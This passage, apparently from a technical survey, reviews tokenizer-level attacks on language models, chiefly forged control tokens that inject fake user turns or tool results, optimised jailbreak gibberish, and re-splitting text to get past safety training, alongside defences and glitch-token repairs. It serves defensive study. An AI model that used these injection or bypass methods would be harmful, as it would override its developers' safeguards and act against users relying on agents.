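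Tokenizer libraries have different defaults for text that contains a special token. OpenAI's tiktoken stops with an error unless the developer has allowed that token. PyTorch's torchtune, a library for fine-tuning models, uses tiktoken but encodes the characters as ordinary text. According to Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* documentation, its default is riskier because it produces the special token, but an option called split_special_tokens uses ordinary tokens instead. When Willison tried both settings on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, the marker for the assistant's turn became the single ID 32001 by default and six ordinary tokens with the option on.

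The option leaves a large gap because it covers only tokens that a model's developers have labelled as special, and many developers leave out the markers around tool calls and reasoning. AI agents depend on these markers to separate a tool's output, which may come from an untrusted web page, from the rest of the prompt. Yang and colleagues tested the tokenizers of 256 popular open chat models and found that all of them could turn text in a user message into a control token by default. With the option on, 56.6 per cent still could, including 85 per cent of Qwen tokenizers but none from Meta, Google or OpenAI. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in 33 of 67 tokenizer configurations, which together serve 255 of the 400 most downloaded chat models.

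Willison thought that Hugging Face's function for filling in chat templates should solve the problem but wanted confirmation. In Yang and colleagues' audit, 99.6 per cent of the tokenizers produced control tokens through that function too.

Yang and colleagues' own method, nameless tokenization, encodes the template and the messages separately. It copies the tokenizer and empties the copy's table linking strings to control tokens, so the copy can't produce a control ID from any text. It then writes the template's control IDs directly into the sequence and encodes everything else with the copy. Every character of a message still reaches the model. On ordinary prompts, the method produced the same tokens as usual for all five models Yang and colleagues tested.

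StruQ's front end reserves a few new tokens as delimiters between instructions and data, and deletes from the data any string that would encode to one of them. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one delimiter can form another. For example, if the delimiter were the word STOP, deleting it from "STSTOPOP" would leave "STOP". The front end also deletes double hash signs, because imitation delimiters made with them had some success in tests. This would damage documents that use double hash signs for headings.

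New delimiters are also untrained tokens at first. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning alone did not teach the model these tokens from scratch, so they initialise each delimiter's embedding with that of an ordinary token with a similar meaning. StruQ also trains the model to ignore instructions in the data, and that part of the method belongs with the training defences.

### What escaping achieves

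Yang and colleagues compared nameless tokenization with deleting the control strings, replacing them with a placeholder, and rewriting them in full-width characters, the wide letters used in East Asian typesetting. The first results column below gives accuracy on 200 questions about text that contains control strings, where the model must, for example, copy the text exactly or count the markers. The other two give attack success rates. All figures are percentages.

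| Treatment of control strings in messages | Questions about the strings | Forged user turn | Forged tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 99.9 | 33.1 |
| Delete | 2.2 | 74.6 | 34.0 |
| Replace with a placeholder | 23.0 | 77.8 | 64.4 |
| Rewrite in full-width characters | 24.1 | 94.7 | 23.8 |
| Nameless tokenization | 59.9 | 92.8 | 7.4 |

Accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed at about 89 per cent throughout, so the choice matters only to people whose text contains these strings, such as programmers working on chat software. Nameless tokenization is clearly the best choice for them.

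Its effect on attacks is mixed. It nearly stopped forged tool results, although most of the reduction came from one model, Qwen3.8-27B. It barely affected forged user turns, because the false boundary still looks like a boundary. The same injected instruction succeeded 62 per cent of the time with no marker and 93 per cent with a misspelled one. The success rate of forged system messages rose from 47 to 68 per cent.

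Zhan and colleagues found a much larger benefit. They placed forged markers in a tool's output and measured how often the model then called a tool the attacker had chosen. Because splitting a marker into ordinary tokens also makes the prompt longer, their baseline prompt kept the control tokens and had the same number of extra tokens elsewhere. On Llama 3.1 8B, splitting the markers reduced attack success from 98 to 40 per cent for instructions to do direct harm. Across Llama, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B, the reduction was 39 to 66 percentage points.

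Qwen3-8B was an exception, with a reduction of at most 8 points. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed its reasoning, the reduction grew to 50 points, which suggests that the model had detected from the text that a new turn had begun. In complete multi-step agent tasks, the benefit was 10 points for Qwen3-8B and 7 for Qwen3-32B.

The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because Yang and colleagues' main test used a system message that only stated the task, which gave the models little reason to distrust an instruction in the user's text. When the system message told the model to treat that text as data, a plain injected instruction succeeded 4 per cent of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, but a forged turn succeeded 98 per cent of the time. Nameless tokenization reduced the forged turn's success rate to 50 per cent. A real control token seems to matter most when something else would otherwise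 have stopped the attack, which is probably often the case for agents that read tool output.

Special tokens in user text can also crash the software that runs a model, sometimes for everyone who shares the server. Ding, Xu and colleagues reported such failures to ten vendors and projects, and described the responses in *Token Injection*, a talk at the 2025 Black Hat Europe security conference. By the time of the talk, vLLM, Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft had fixed the problem, while SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Ollama and Hugging Face's inference server had not responded. The MLX project replied that it wasn't a vulnerability, and Meta said users could only do it to themselves. Ding and colleagues estimate that almost no open models switch on Hugging Face's protection, and say that inference software won't start with it on.

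### Normalising characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, often has more than one way to write the same text. The letter "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. The two look identical but have different bytes, so a tokenizer may turn them into different tokens. Normalisation converts such variants to a single form.

The Unicode Standard defines four normalisation forms. NFC and NFD only choose between the joined and separated versions of a character, which is harmless for nearly all text. NFKC and NFKD also replace unusual variants with plainer ones, such as full-width letters with ordinary letters and the single character "ﬁ" with "f" and "i". This can restore a disguised word to its usual tokens, but it also loses information. For example, NFKC turns 10⁶ into 106, which is a serious error in a physics question.

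None of the four normalisation forms turns a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a", because they are different letters. The Unicode Consortium publishes a table of easily confused characters, which is useful for checking whether two usernames look alike, but using it to rewrite messages would corrupt ordinary Russian. Normalisation also leaves most famous glitch tokens unchanged, since a string like " SolidGoldMagikarp" consists of plain Latin letters.

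Removing invisible characters damages text in several scripts. Persian uses a zero-width non-joiner inside many words to stop two letters from connecting. Sinhala needs a zero-width joiner to write some consonant clusters, including the one in "Sri Lanka". Some emoji also depend on invisible characters. A family emoji splits into separate people without its joiners, and the flag of England becomes a plain black flag without its tag characters. A more careful sanitiser would keep a joiner where the neighbouring characters give it a function and remove it elsewhere, such as between two Latin letters.

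The order of the steps matters because normalisation can create a control string. If a program escapes a marker by rewriting it in full-width characters, applying NFKC later restores the original. Yang and colleagues generated 16,415 variants of control strings by changing case, adding spaces and zero-width characters, using full-width letters and applying all four normalisation forms. Without a defence, 27.3 per cent produced a control token. With Hugging Face's option on, 5.1 per cent still did, and 18.3 per cent did on Qwen3.8-27B. Filters that searched for the exact strings stopped all of them, as did nameless tokenization.

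Normalising in the wrong place could strengthen an attack. Zhan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which rewriting a forged template in look-alike characters cut its success rate on Qwen3 from 54.8 to 17.5 per cent. A sanitiser that converted those characters back would undo the reduction, unless the encoder that follows cannot produce control tokens.

### Random splits and paraphrases

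The same text can usually be split into tokens in many ways. With the toy vocabulary built from "than", "that" and "hat", "than" can be split in four ways, as one token, as "tha" and "n", as "t", "ha" and "n", or as four letters. A string of $n$ characters has up to $2^{n-1}$ splits. The tokenizer's usual choice is the canonical tokenisation, and retokenisation means using one of the others.

BPE-dropout, a technique originally meant for training, splits words at random by skipping each merge with probability $p$. If $p$ is 0.4, "than" stays one token only if all three of its merges happen, which has a probability of $0.6^3$, or about 22 per cent. It has a 40 per cent chance of becoming four letters and a 24 per cent chance of becoming "t", "ha" and "n".

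In the remaining 14 per cent of cases, the result is "tha" and "n". The token "tha" is the merge fragment that never appeared in the toy model's training data. Random splitting can therefore put an under-trained token into text that had none, so on its own it is a poor defence against glitch tokens.

The idea makes more sense against optimised gibberish, which may depend on an exact sequence of tokens. In 2023, Jain and colleagues tested it on the same 20-token attacks they had used to test their perplexity filter. They also tested paraphrasing, in which GPT-3.5 rewrote each prompt before the target model read it. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, with ranges where the two experiments differed slightly.

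| Model | Request without gibberish | With gibberish | Gibberish and BPE-dropout (p = 0.4) | Gibberish and paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5–6 | 79 | 52 | 5 |
| Guanaco-7B | 31 | 95–96 | 52 | 33 |
| Falcon-7B | 78 | 70 | 78 | – |
| Alpaca-7B | 95 | 96 | – | 88 |

Falcon and Alpaca answered most harmful requests even without the attack, so only the Vicuna and Guanaco results are much use for judging either defence. Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the attack's advantage on both models, while BPE-dropout removed about a third of it on Vicuna and two thirds on Guanaco.

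BPE-dropout also made refusals less reliable. On Vicuna, the share of harmful requests that succeeded without any gibberish rose from 6 to 11 per cent. Jain and colleagues suggest that models learn to refuse harmful requests in their usual tokenisation and are worse at it when the tokens change. This is consistent with work by Geh and colleagues, cited by Zhan and colleagues, that got past safety training by re-splitting the text of a request. An attacker who can only type text doesn't control how the server splits it, but a server that splits at random may produce a split that helps the attacker.

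BPE-dropout and paraphrasing both made ordinary answers worse. With BPE-dropout, Vicuna's answers beat a reference model's 48 per cent of the time, down from 54, and Guanaco's did so 49 per cent of the time, down from 53. Paraphrasing lowered quality by about 10 per cent on Vicuna and Alpaca and 15 per cent on Guanaco, partly because GPT-3.5 sometimes answered the instruction instead of rewording it. Paraphrasing also adds a call to a second model.

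Paraphrasing is less likely to help when the question is about the rare token. A faithful rewording of "What is fortawesome?" still has to contain "fortawesome", and the rewriting model may also misread the name.

### How well models read unusual splits

Defences based on retokenisation rely on the model's ability to read combinations of tokens that did not appear in its training. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability on 20 benchmarks by re-encoding the whole prompt. With random splits, Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4 per cent of its normal score, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7 per cent and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1 per cent. With every character as a separate token, the figures were 90.8, 79.4 and 62.0 per cent.

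Performance generally fell as the splits became finer, and it fell more on multiple-choice questions than on questions with short written answers. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a longer answer gives the model some normally tokenised text of its own to build on.

A loss of 6.6 per cent amounts to almost five points per benchmark for Qwen, which is far too much to impose on every request to stop a few attacks. The results are more encouraging for a defence that re-encodes only one or two words.

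Models get most of their tolerance for unusual token splits from instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Zheng and colleagues found that base models given a prompt split into characters produced garbled text, with words like "haviin", and that under a third of the words were among the 10,000 most common in English. They argue that both kinds of model treat an odd split as misspelled text, but a base model continues in the same style while a chat model answers in its own. Retokenisation is therefore a riskier defence for base models, which some companies use for plain text completion.

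Tolerance of non-canonical tokenisation also varies by language, as Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) report in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*. They compared the canonical tokenisation of a text with random and character-level splits. To sample the random splits fairly, they drew a diagram with a point for each position in the text and an arrow for each token that fits between two positions, so that each route from start to end is one possible split. Their result means a test in English is a weak guide to how much a retokenisation defence would degrade performance for people who write in other languages.

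Unusual splits can also improve a model's accuracy. Splitting the prompt into characters raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 66.5 to 73.5 per cent at counting letters and from 68.6 to 82.9 per cent at describing what code does. Grouping digits from the right instead of the left raised its accuracy from 36.5 to 70.2 per cent at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers.

The letter-counting result suggests that re-encoding a glitch token can help a model pass the length test just by making the string easier to count. This probably explains some of the repairs in the next experiment.

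### Choosing a split for each bad token

GlitchPatch, from Tang and colleagues, re-encodes only the tokens on a list of known glitch tokens. In their merge-deletion experiment, no fixed splitting depth worked for every token, so GlitchPatch tests the model to find a good split for each one. Most of the work happens before the model is deployed.

The program first maps the possible replacements as a graph, much like Ghosh and Jyothi's diagram. The points are positions between the bytes of the glitch token, and a normal token that matches the bytes between positions $i$ and $j$ is an arrow from $i$ to $j$. If "tha" is the glitch token in the toy vocabulary, the routes are "t" and "ha", or "t", "h" and "a". If the vocabulary also contained "th", from some other word, "th" and "a" would be another route, even though BPE never built "tha" that way.

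Tang and colleagues found that GlitchPatch fixed 73.8 per cent of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B when it could use only pieces from BPE's own merge history, and 87.5 per cent when it could use the whole vocabulary.

Some glitch tokens have more than 50 routes, and testing all of them fully would take too long. GlitchPatch therefore ranks them with a cheaper proxy score. For a route $p$ made of tokens $v_1, \dots, v_k$,

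$$J(p) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \hat f(v_j) + 0.5 \sum_{j=2}^{k} \hat f(v_{j-1}, v_j) + 0.02\,\Delta(p) ,$$

where $\hat f(v)$ is the share of three short prompts that the model fails with token $v$, $\hat f(u,v)$ is the same for two neighbouring tokens, and $\Delta(p)$ is the number of tokens that the replacement adds. Lower is better.

Suppose a route has two tokens, and the model fails one of the three prompts for one token and one for the pair. The route's score is 0.33 + 0.17 + 0.02 = 0.52. Another route has three tokens, and the model fails no prompts for the single tokens and one prompt for one pair. Its score is 0 + 0.17 + 0.04 = 0.21. Lower scores are better, so the second route ranks higher even though it is longer. GlitchPatch keeps the eight best routes that add at most eight tokens.

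Each of the eight then has to pass three check tests, one each for repeating, spelling and counting. GlitchPatch compares the survivors on 12 further prompts, some of them harder, such as spelling the string backwards or picking it out of a list. The utility of replacing the glitch token $g$ with the route $p$ is

$$U(g,p) = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12} - 2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - 0.02\,\frac{\Delta(p)}{8} ,$$

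where $m_+$ is the number of prompts the model passed with the original token, $N_{\text{fix}}$ is the number that it failed before and now passes, and $N_{\text{reg}}$ is the number that it passed before and now fails.

The middle term heavily penalises replacements that break prompts the model already passed. Suppose the model passed eight of the 12 prompts with the original token. A replacement that adds two tokens, fixes three failures and breaks one success scores 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.005 = −0.005. A replacement that adds one token, fixes only two failures and breaks nothing scores about 0.16. GlitchPatch ranks the second higher, and it rejects any replacement with a utility of 0.05 or less.

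The winning replacement must pass four calibration tests with new wording. If it fails any of them, GlitchPatch leaves the glitch token unchanged and doesn't try the runner-up, because repeated attempts would make the calibration tests part of the selection. If it passes all four, GlitchPatch stores a rule that replaces the glitch token's ID with the new IDs.

When a user sends a message, the tokenizer encodes it as usual. GlitchPatch looks up each ID in its table and replaces any that have a rule with other IDs. The new sequence decodes to the same text. As with an ID filter, a rule for "rastructure" doesn't affect "Infrastructure".

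### What GlitchPatch fixes

Across ten models, GlitchPatch fixed 85.10 per cent of the glitch tokens on average, ranging from 80.5 per cent in the smaller Gemma 4 model to 91.0 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B. The average glitch rate fell from 14.88 to 2.27 per cent of the vocabulary. The average fix rate was still 82.2 per cent among only the tokens that the models could not repeat, a restriction that rules out easier counting as an explanation.

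Normal tokens could not regress, because the table contains none. This guarantee does not cover tokens that fail only the length test. Such a token may work well in a sentence, and a new split could make it work worse there. The utility function discourages these replacements but does not rule them out.

Replacing a token seems not to harm the model's answers about neighbouring words. Tang and colleagues put repaired tokens in 1,500 sentences and asked questions about the ordinary words nearby. The replacement corrected six answers and made seven correct ones wrong.

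GlitchPatch chooses its replacements by how well the model repeats, spells and counts, and the fix rate measures the same skills with different wording, so tests on other tasks are more informative. On Tang and colleagues' samples of glitch tokens, GlitchPatch raised the share of relevant answers about named things from 43.7 to 69.3 per cent. Accuracy rose from 39.5 to 65.7 per cent at copying a sentence and from 52.6 to 68.3 per cent at completing code. Despite these large gains, about a third of the answers were still wrong.

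Splitting every glitch token into single characters or bytes would be much simpler, but it fixes far fewer of them. The table gives fix rates in per cent.

| Model | Characters or bytes, at most eight tokens added | Characters or bytes, no limit | GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.8 | 47.6 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35.4 | 51.3 | 87.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36.0 | 53.9 | 89.0 |

The limit of eight added tokens explains some of the difference, because most glitch tokens are too long to split into characters without exceeding it. Without the limit, the simple method still fixes only about half. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that models do worse with finer splits, although the losses they measured were much smaller. A model can guess a badly split word from its context in a benchmark question, but not when it has to copy or spell an unfamiliar string.

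In Qwen3.8-27B, 5 per cent of glitch tokens have no alternative token sequence, mostly because they are single bytes or other short units that cannot be split further. Another 5.6 per cent had alternatives that were not useful enough to accept, and 1.7 per cent received a rule but failed the final tests. GlitchPatch worked more often on tokens with more alternatives, fixing 85 per cent of those with one to three and 99 per cent of those with more than 50.

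GlitchPatch can't correct what the model writes, since it changes only the input.

### Running costs

Looking up IDs takes about a quarter of a millisecond. When one request in ten contained a glitch token with a rule, GlitchPatch increased the average response time by 0.065 per cent. In the three models that Tang and colleagues measured separately, requests that triggered a rule took 0.33 to 0.71 per cent longer because the model had more tokens to process, but even that would be hard for a user to notice.

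Keeping the table up to date takes more computation. A split that works for one version of a model may fail in the next, so a provider has to rebuild the table after any change to the weights or the tokenizer, including fine-tuning. Building the table on eight A100 graphics processors took from 0.36 hours for Mistral 7B to 2.08 hours for Llama 3.1 70B. The procedure takes the list of glitch tokens as given, so finding them again presumably adds to that time. A company that fine-tunes a separate model for each customer would need a table for each model.

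GlitchPatch requires control over the token IDs that the model receives, but not access to the model's weights. A customer who can send only text can't use it, because the provider's tokenizer would turn the characters back into the glitch token.

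## Repairing the model's response to rare tokens

A provider that controls a model's weights can change how the model responds to an input without changing the text or the token IDs. GlitchEdit changes a glitch token's embedding. GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner both work in the model's later layers. GlitchProber adjusts activations as the model runs, while GlitchCleaner adds a small trained component. All three methods start from a list of detected glitch tokens, so they do nothing for a token missing from that list.

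### Nudging neurons towards normal values

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. In most current models, the MLP multiplies its input $x$ by two weight matrices, $W_1$ and $W_2$, and uses the first result as a gate that scales the second:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \big(\sigma(xW_1) \odot xW_2\big)\,W_3 ,$$

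where $\sigma$ is a simple function of each number and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The individual numbers in $\sigma(xW_1)$ and $xW_2$ are the activations of the layer's neurons.

Zhang and colleagues found that glitch tokens disturb these activations most in the later layers, so GlitchProber makes its repairs in the same layers it uses to detect glitch tokens. Changing the last few layers as well made the repair less effective. GlitchProber does not change attention, because doing so might disrupt the links between tokens.

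To measure how neurons normally behave, GlitchProber first runs a random tenth of the normal tokens through the model and records the activation $a_i$ of each neuron $i$. It classes a neuron as normally active if its activation exceeds a threshold $m$ on over 99 per cent of those tokens, and as normally quiet if its activation exceeds $m$ on none of them. Zhang and colleagues set $m$ to 1. GlitchProber leaves all other neurons unchanged.

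When the model processes a listed token, GlitchProber changes the activations in the chosen layers and passes the results on:

$$a_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} a_i + \beta & \text{if neuron } i \text{ is normally active,} \\ a_i / \alpha & \text{if neuron } i \text{ is normally quiet.} \end{cases}$$

The two factors depend on how far glitch tokens differ from normal ones on average:

$$\beta = k_1 \cdot \mathrm{mean}\big(a_i^{\text{normal}} - a_i^{\text{glitch}}\big) + b_1 , \qquad \alpha = k_2 \cdot \mathrm{mean}\!\left(\frac{a_i^{\text{glitch}}}{a_i^{\text{normal}}}\right) + b_2 ,$$

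with the first average over the normally active neurons and the second over the quiet ones. The constants $k_1$, $b_1$, $k_2$ and $b_2$ vary by model. If $\beta$ is 1.5 and $\alpha$ is 4, a normally active neuron at 0.5 rises to 2, and a quiet neuron at 6 falls to 1.5.

The correction is crude because every neuron in a group gets the same adjustment, however far it is from its normal value. The correction can make the model's activity look more ordinary, but it contains no information about the particular string, such as how it is spelled. It therefore presumably works only on tokens that the model has already learned something about.

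Zhang and colleagues tested the method on five models with between 2.5 and 7.7 billion parameters. It repaired 50.06 per cent of the tokens that had failed their repetition test, with rates ranging from 37.6 per cent in Mistral 7B to 62.6 per cent in Llama 2 7B. A simpler version that used $\beta = 1.5$ and $\alpha = 4$ for every model averaged 36.79 per cent. Calculating the factors separately made little difference on Llama 2, where the simpler version repaired 59.2 per cent, but nearly tripled the rate on Mistral, from 12.9 to 37.6 per cent.

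The repair lowered Llama 2's scores on ordinary tasks. Accuracy fell from 45.3 to 41.7 per cent on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and from 31.5 to 30.1 per cent on GSM8K. The share of HumanEval programming problems solved on the first try fell from 12.9 to 10.3 per cent. Zhang and colleagues call the repaired model comparable to the original, which seems generous given that its programming score fell by a fifth. But fine-tuning the whole model on repetition questions did much more damage.

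GlitchProber leaves the weights unchanged, but it has to read and overwrite activations while the model is running, which a company that rents access to the model can't do.

### Moving the embedding

GlitchEdit, which Tang and colleagues introduced in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, changes one row of the embedding table for each glitch token and needs no training. It mixes the token's embedding $e_g$ with those of nearby normal tokens. If the $k$ neighbours $v_1, \dots, v_k$ have equal weight, the new embedding is

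$$e_g' = (1-\alpha)\,e_g + \frac{\alpha}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_{v_j} ,$$

where $\alpha$ is now the neighbours' share of the mix, between 0 and 1.

Suppose a glitch token has the embedding (0.1, 0.1) and its two neighbours have (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.4). The neighbours' average is (0.7, 0.6). With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the glitch token's embedding moves to (0.4, 0.35), and its length rises from 0.14 to 0.53.

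A larger $\alpha$ makes the embedding more ordinary but also less distinctive. With one neighbour and $\alpha$ at 1, the glitch token's embedding becomes an exact copy of the neighbour's, and the model can't tell the two tokens apart. The best mix therefore has to be found by testing. For their later *GlitchPatch* paper, Tang and colleagues varied $\alpha$ in steps of 0.1 and $k$ from 1 to 10, which gives 100 possible edits per token. Their program keeps an edit only if the model then behaves correctly, and otherwise restores the original row.

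It isn't obvious why this edit should help a model copy or spell a string, since the neighbours' embeddings represent other strings. A token with some training may have useful neighbours, such as the same word with a capital letter, but a completely untrained token's neighbours are close to it by accident. For an untrained token, the edit probably gives the model a vector that it can process normally but that doesn't identify the string. This might be enough to restore a refusal, though not to produce a correct copy.

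Applying GlitchEdit requires permission to change the weights, but the edited model runs on the same software at the same speed. Tied models carry an extra risk because they also use the input table to score outputs. The edited token's score becomes the same mix of its old score and its neighbours' scores, so the model may write the token where it would have written a neighbour. Untied models avoid this because the edit can change the input table alone.

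*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, by Tang and colleagues, reports the main published result for GlitchEdit, which reduced the average rate of unsafe answers from 96.36 to 2.87 per cent while maintaining the models' overall performance.

### An adapter with a switch

GlitchProber applies a fixed formula to the later layers. Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, train a correction for those layers instead. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to it. Their version includes a switch, $\lambda$:

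$$W' = W + \lambda\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,AB ,$$

where $r$ is the number of columns in $A$ and $\alpha$ here sets the strength of the correction. They set both to 4, so the factor $\alpha/r$ is 1.

The thin matrices keep the adapter small. In Llama 2 7B, $W_1$ has 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns, or about 45 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ together have only 60,416. GlitchCleaner adds one such pair to $W_1$ and another to $W_2$ in each of the ten layers that GlitchProber also uses, for a total of about 1.2 million numbers, or 0.02 per cent of the model's size. Fan and colleagues chose $W_1$ and $W_2$ because, of the parts of each layer they compared, these had the outputs that differed most between glitch and normal tokens.

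The preparation has three steps:

1. The program removes special tokens, unreachable entries and entries that don't decode to valid text. In Llama 2 7B, this removes 229 of the 32,000 entries.
2. It asks the model to repeat each remaining token, with the beginning of the answer already supplied, and lists the failures. There were 4,743 in Llama 2 7B.
3. It pairs each failed prompt with the correct answer and trains $A$ and $B$ on these pairs with the rest of the model frozen.

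When a user sends a message, the program checks the token IDs against the list and sets $\lambda$ to 1 if any of them match. Otherwise $\lambda$ is 0, and the model computes exactly what it did before the repair.

A single match switches the adapter on for the whole input, so one glitch token in a long document changes how the model processes all the other words. Fan and colleagues call the method lossless, but that is guaranteed only for inputs without a listed token. On a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the repair raised the MMLU score from 38.14 to 40.27 and lowered the GSM8K score from 10.99 to 9.33. The adapter can change an answer only when it is on, so it must have been on for at least 2 per cent of the MMLU questions. Averaged over five models, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, with MMLU rising from 50.77 to 51.06 and GSM8K falling from 31.43 to 31.04.

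GlitchCleaner repaired an average of 86.88 per cent of glitch tokens in the five models that Zhang and colleagues had used, from 69.4 per cent in the small Gemma model to 94.8 per cent in Mistral 7B. On three newer models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it repaired between 93.7 and 98.4 per cent. When Fan and colleagues built similar training sets for spelling and length on Llama 2, it repaired 94.4 per cent of the spelling failures and 92.5 per cent of the length failures.

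The repetition tests use the same tokens and prompt wording as the training, so the rates measure how well the adapter learned its training answers. They are little evidence of how the model responds when a user asks what the token means or puts it in code.

Fan and colleagues measured speed with Llama 2 7B on an H200 graphics processor. The original model produced 66.30 tokens a second and the model with GlitchCleaner produced 62.83, which is 5 per cent slower. A simple implementation of GlitchProber produced only 11.82, so a response took more than five times as long as with the original model. Most of this delay probably came from the implementation. When Tang and colleagues ran both methods for *GlitchPatch*, GlitchProber added about 9 per cent to the response time and GlitchCleaner about 1 per cent.

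GlitchProber's effect on ordinary tasks also varied between the two papers that measured it on Llama 2 7B. Zhang and colleagues recorded a loss of 3.6 points on MMLU, while Fan and colleagues recorded a loss of 0.07. But when Fan and colleagues tested 01.AI's Yi-6B, GlitchProber reduced its GSM8K score from 40.71 to 11.22. A provider would need to test GlitchProber on its own model before relying on either paper's figures.

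### Four repairs on the same tokens

The *GlitchPatch* paper compares the three internal repairs with GlitchPatch, which re-encodes each listed token as a sequence of normal ones. Tang and colleagues evaluated all four methods on ten models, using the same lists of glitch tokens and the same repetition, spelling and length tests. The table gives averages over the ten models, except for the number of normal tokens broken, which is a total.

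| | GlitchProber | GlitchEdit | GlitchCleaner | GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix rate | 24.63% | 58.39% | 70.73% | 85.10% |
| Glitch tokens left, as a share of the vocabulary (14.88% before repair) | 11.37% | 6.30% | 4.53% | 2.27% |
| Normal tokens broken | 382 | 182 | 713 | 0 |
| Preparation time on eight A100 processors | 2.19 hours | 4.28 hours | 10.41 hours | 0.89 hours |
| Added response time | about 9.2% | none | about 1.0% | under 0.1% |

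The four methods ranked in the same order on every model. GlitchPatch's lead over GlitchCleaner ranged from 5 points on GLM-4.7 to 24 on Deepseek-vl2.

GlitchPatch breaks no normal tokens, which Tang and colleagues emphasise, but this is a small advantage in practice. Even GlitchCleaner broke fewer than one in 2,000 of the roughly 1.58 million normal tokens in the ten vocabularies, whereas deleting merge rules broke 6 to 10 per cent. The internal repairs also lowered general exam scores by only 0.04 to 0.18 points.

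Tang and colleagues also argue that companies test a model and the software that runs it as a unit, so any change inside the model requires repeating the tests. This objection is strong against GlitchProber, which intervenes while the model runs. It is weaker against GlitchEdit, which produces an ordinary file of weights, although a company would still want to test the edited model. GlitchCleaner's main practical drawback is training time, which reached 22.5 hours for Llama 3.1 70B.

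Tang and colleagues also tested each repair on their three more realistic tasks, using samples of glitch tokens from five models. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Task | No repair | GlitchProber | GlitchEdit | GlitchCleaner | GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about named things | 43.7 | 45.2 | 51.4 | 58.4 | 69.3 |
| Copying a sentence | 39.5 | 41.3 | 47.0 | 53.8 | 65.7 |
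| Completing code | 52.6 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 61.3 | 68.3 |
| All three | 45.2 | 46.8 | 51.9 | 57.9 | 67.8 |

GlitchProber's gain of 1.6 points is small even for its low fix rate. On these five models, GlitchProber fixed an average of 25 per cent of the glitch tokens, GlitchEdit 59 per cent, GlitchCleaner 71 per cent and GlitchPatch 85 per cent. Dividing the gain in accuracy by the share of tokens fixed gives about 6 points per fixed token for GlitchProber, 11 for GlitchEdit, 18 for GlitchCleaner and 27 for GlitchPatch. This estimate is rough, because a repair can also affect tokens that it doesn't fully fix, but it suggests that tokens which pass the same three tests after repair are not equally well repaired.

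GlitchPatch's benefit should extend to more tasks than that of activation adjustments or adapters, plausibly because it gives the model pieces that it already handles well in many contexts. An adjustment to the activations may be just enough for the model to copy a token in a simple prompt, and an adapter may learn the answers to only a particular kind of question.

The internal repairs could also interfere with the words around a glitch token. In the 1,500-sentence test that Tang and colleagues also used for GlitchPatch, GlitchProber corrected five answers and spoiled 16, GlitchEdit corrected six and spoiled 11, and GlitchCleaner corrected five and spoiled 12. GlitchCleaner switches on for the whole input, but these results suggest that this does little harm in a single sentence. The effect on a long document could be different.

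### Why the fix rates fell

GlitchProber's fix rate in this comparison is about half the rate in its own paper, and GlitchCleaner's is 16 points lower than in its own. One plausible reason is that the papers define glitch tokens differently. The original papers count repetition failures in their main results, while *GlitchPatch* also counts tokens that fail only the spelling or length test.

The broader definition is not the reason. When Tang and colleagues counted only repetition failures, the average fix rates fell slightly, to 22.9 per cent for GlitchProber, 56.1 for GlitchEdit, 68.3 for GlitchCleaner and 82.2 for GlitchPatch. Tokens that a model can't repeat seem to be harder to repair than those it can't spell or count. The rates might fall further under a stricter definition, such as Wu, Gao and colleagues' requirement that a token fail under every wording of the prompt.

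Another possible reason is that the models in *GlitchPatch* are mostly newer, and many are larger. This could explain part of GlitchProber's decline, because Zhang and colleagues tested none of the same models. It can't explain all of GlitchCleaner's decline, because both papers include Llama 3.1 8B, for which Fan and colleagues report a repair rate of 95.09 per cent and Tang and colleagues report 68.07 per cent.

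Differences in how the papers test for a repair probably account for much of this 27-point gap. Fan and colleagues reused the training prompt, supplied the beginning of the answer and left out tokens that don't decode to valid text. Tang and colleagues asked for an exact copy without such help and kept tokens that hold only part of a character. If the adapter had partly memorised its training prompt, changing the wording would lower its score in this way.

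Prompt wording may also have inflated GlitchProber's original score. Zhang and colleagues used a bare repetition prompt and probably counted some correct answers as failures because they were in an unexpected format. A small change to the activations might be enough to fix these apparent failures.

Tang and colleagues also had to set up the competing methods themselves, and researchers usually know best how to tune their own. For GlitchProber, they built the profile of normal behaviour from 2,000 tokens, whereas Zhang and colleagues' rule of one tenth would have required over 10,000 for Llama 3.1 8B. With a smaller profile, more neurons will appear always quiet by chance, so the repair may suppress some that it should leave alone. The concern about tuning doesn't apply to GlitchEdit, since the same two lead authors, Kunsheng Tang and Peigui Qi, wrote both papers.

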